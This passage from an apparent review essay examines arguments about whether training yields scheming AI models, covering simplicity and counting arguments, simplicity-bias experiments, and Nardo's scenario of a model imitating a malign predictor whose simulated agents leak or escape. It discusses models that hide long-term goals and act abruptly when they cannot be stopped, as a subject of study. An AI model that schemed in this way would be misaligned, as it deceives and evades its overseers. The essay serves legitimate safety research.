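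Under the universal prior, however, a saving of 50 bits is enormous, since it means odds of 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) to one. Whether the saving matters in practice therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions. If training resembles drawing random weights and keeping those that fit, each weight that must have a particular value lowers the probability by some factor, and 50 such weights could be decisive. If simplicity matters only because spare parameters can improve performance elsewhere, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion makes little difference. Carlsmith finds the second account more compelling, though he mentions evidence for the first and says he hasn't looked into it in depth.

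Carlsmith also asks what the schemers would want. If only simplicity mattered, training should produce the simplest long-term goal, whatever the training task was. Suppose this goal is "maximize hydrogen". A network trained to collect gold coins in a game should then end up caring about hydrogen, even though hydrogen never appeared in the game. He is sceptical of predictions like this. One could reply that training makes gold coins an easier concept to use as a goal than hydrogen, but then it should also make the trainers' intended goal easier to use, and the schemer would lose some of its advantage.

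### The argument from counting

A related argument relies on counting possibilities instead of measuring them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to scheming, the argument is that many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would lead it to do what its trainers want as an end in itself, so we should expect schemers.

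Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

Almost all of them give nonsense on new problems, so by the same reasoning the network should have learned one of those. Instead, it learned to add well enough to solve problems it had not seen.

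Training can produce networks that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those from ordinary training, yet an ordinarily trained network got 98.5 per cent of new cases right.

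Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every possibility gets the same probability if nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a probability of 50 per cent if the only two possibilities are that it happens and that it doesn't. They also deny that a network has a separate part that holds a goal. On their view, people attribute goals to a system to describe how it behaves, so it makes no sense to imagine that training selects a goal from a long list and that the behaviour then follows from it. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

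Hubinger replied that the parody wrongly counts functions, whereas the arguments he accepts count the programs or weight settings that produce them. A commenter illustrated the difference with a network that acts like a one-megabyte file. Memorising the examples fills half the file and leaves 4 million bits free, so there are 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> versions of the file that memorise. A general rule that needed only 1,000 bytes would leave 7,992,000 bits free, so it would have 2<sup>3,992,000</sup> times as many versions. Counting versions therefore correctly predicts that the network will generalise. Rathmanner and Hutter derived the universal prior by the same method.

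The reply defends the counting argument by turning it into the simplicity argument. In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant called the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". A program that begins "the goal is" and takes the rest from the random bits that follow is shorter than one that includes the full statement "the goal is helpfulness". Another participant wondered what counting still adds once simplicity determines the weights.

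Belrose objected that nobody has shown that reasoning about Turing machines applies to neural networks, and thought Hubinger's version merely repackaged Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Hubinger answered that he had used Turing machines only to show where the parody goes wrong, and that his belief in deceptive alignment didn't depend on them. He would gladly count actual weight settings instead, but he didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it. I think the parody still works against anyone who counts goals or functions equally, but the simplicity argument lacks the measurements it needs.

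An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues provides some evidence about simple goals in small networks. They trained a network on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games fixed this. A defender of Belrose and Pope's conclusion pointed out that a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those games, and the network learned none of them. The reply was that a schemer would collect the coin whatever its goal, and that a network of this kind is far too limited to scheme. So the experiment provides good evidence about ordinary mistakes but almost none about schemers. *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, an unfinished survey of five documents that argue for such priors, doesn't consider the arguments conclusive either.

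### Measurements of simplicity bias

Researchers have tested more directly whether networks favour simple functions. Carlsmith reports that in 2021 Mingard discussed evidence that random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. Mingard connected this preference with the Levin bound, a theorem that predicts it.

Mingard and colleagues took this further in a 2025 paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> such functions, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and most of them have no short description. They could strengthen or weaken the networks' preference for simple functions by changing how widely the starting weights varied. By combining the measured preference with the training data, they could predict which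 functions gradient descent would find. In the networks that generalised well, the preference was strong enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises, which explains why counting functions alone doesn't predict what they learn. But these functions are tiny tables of answers, too small to contain a goal or a plan, so the result doesn't provide an estimate of how much a preference for simplicity would count against a schemer.

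In the 2024 paper *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on universal machines and trained several kinds of network to predict the output. A network that did this perfectly, on unlimited data, would approximate Solomonoff induction. Larger networks generally predicted better, and training on these programs' output helped them predict other sequences. This shows that networks can learn some of the universal prior's biases from data generated by it, but not that they have those biases when they learn from text or images. The programs also ran for a limited time and printed short sequences, so there is no reason to expect that they contained civilisations.

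Belrose and Pope note that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never generalise worse, which again contradicts the simple counting argument. Hubinger drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, arguing that a larger network can represent algorithms that take more computation, so its limit on computation matters less and its bias towards simplicity matters more. If that is right, networks resemble the universal prior more as they grow, although even the largest has a limit on computation, which the universal prior lacks.

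Belrose doubts the resemblance altogether. In a reply to readers, Belrose reported researching the sense in which networks prefer simple functions, and expected to be "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Belrose and Pope say that networks are instead known to favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. They also say that a deep network acts like a collection of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Both points count against schemers if they still hold for much larger systems, but they are inferences from general features of networks, because nobody had measured the preference for or against scheming itself. Sterkenburg is among those who criticise Solomonoff induction even as a theoretical ideal for machine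 learning.

### A network that imitates a flawed predictor

In *Prosaic misalignment from the Solomonoff Predictor* (December 2022), Cleo Nardo suggested that a network might also inherit the problem by learning to reason about a malign predictor. Nardo had at first thought that Christiano's argument had little to do with real AI, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction and agents whose program is long could shift its forecasts only slightly.

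Alice finds a box with a red button and wants to know whether it makes ice cream. She doesn't know that pressing the button would release "gremlins", Nardo's name for the agents. She asks a machine that simulates every possible world, keeps the worlds that match her evidence and reports the share in which the box makes ice cream. In some of those worlds, gremlins send the simulated Alice a working ice-cream maker, hoping that the real Alice will press her button. Suppose 1,000 worlds match her evidence, and 100 of them would contain an ice-cream maker without the gremlins' involvement. If gremlins send ice-cream makers in 50 of the other worlds, the machine's answer rises from 10 to 15 per cent.

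Nardo calls this a level-1 leak, in which the gremlins haven't left their simulation. At level 2 they exploit a flaw in the software to make the machine print 99 per cent. At level 3 they get out of the machine, perhaps through the internet or because Alice pressed the button.

Suppose Alice asks a language model instead. It might have learned to estimate how likely the box is to make ice cream, which is what she wants, or it might have learned to estimate *what such a machine would report*. Both could fit its training equally well. In the second case, the model will raise its answer a little if it predicts that the machine has a level-1 leak, and it may answer 99 per cent if it predicts a level-2 leak. It doesn't have to simulate any gremlins to do this, because it only needs the argument, which it could learn from Christiano's post.

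This version avoids the enormous running times and does not require training to produce a schemer. It needs a network that has learned to answer as an imaginary machine would, which is a strange thing to learn from ordinary data. Examples in which the machine is wrong would teach the network not to imitate it, if the trainers know the right answers. Nardo presents this as a possibility and reports no network that behaves this way.
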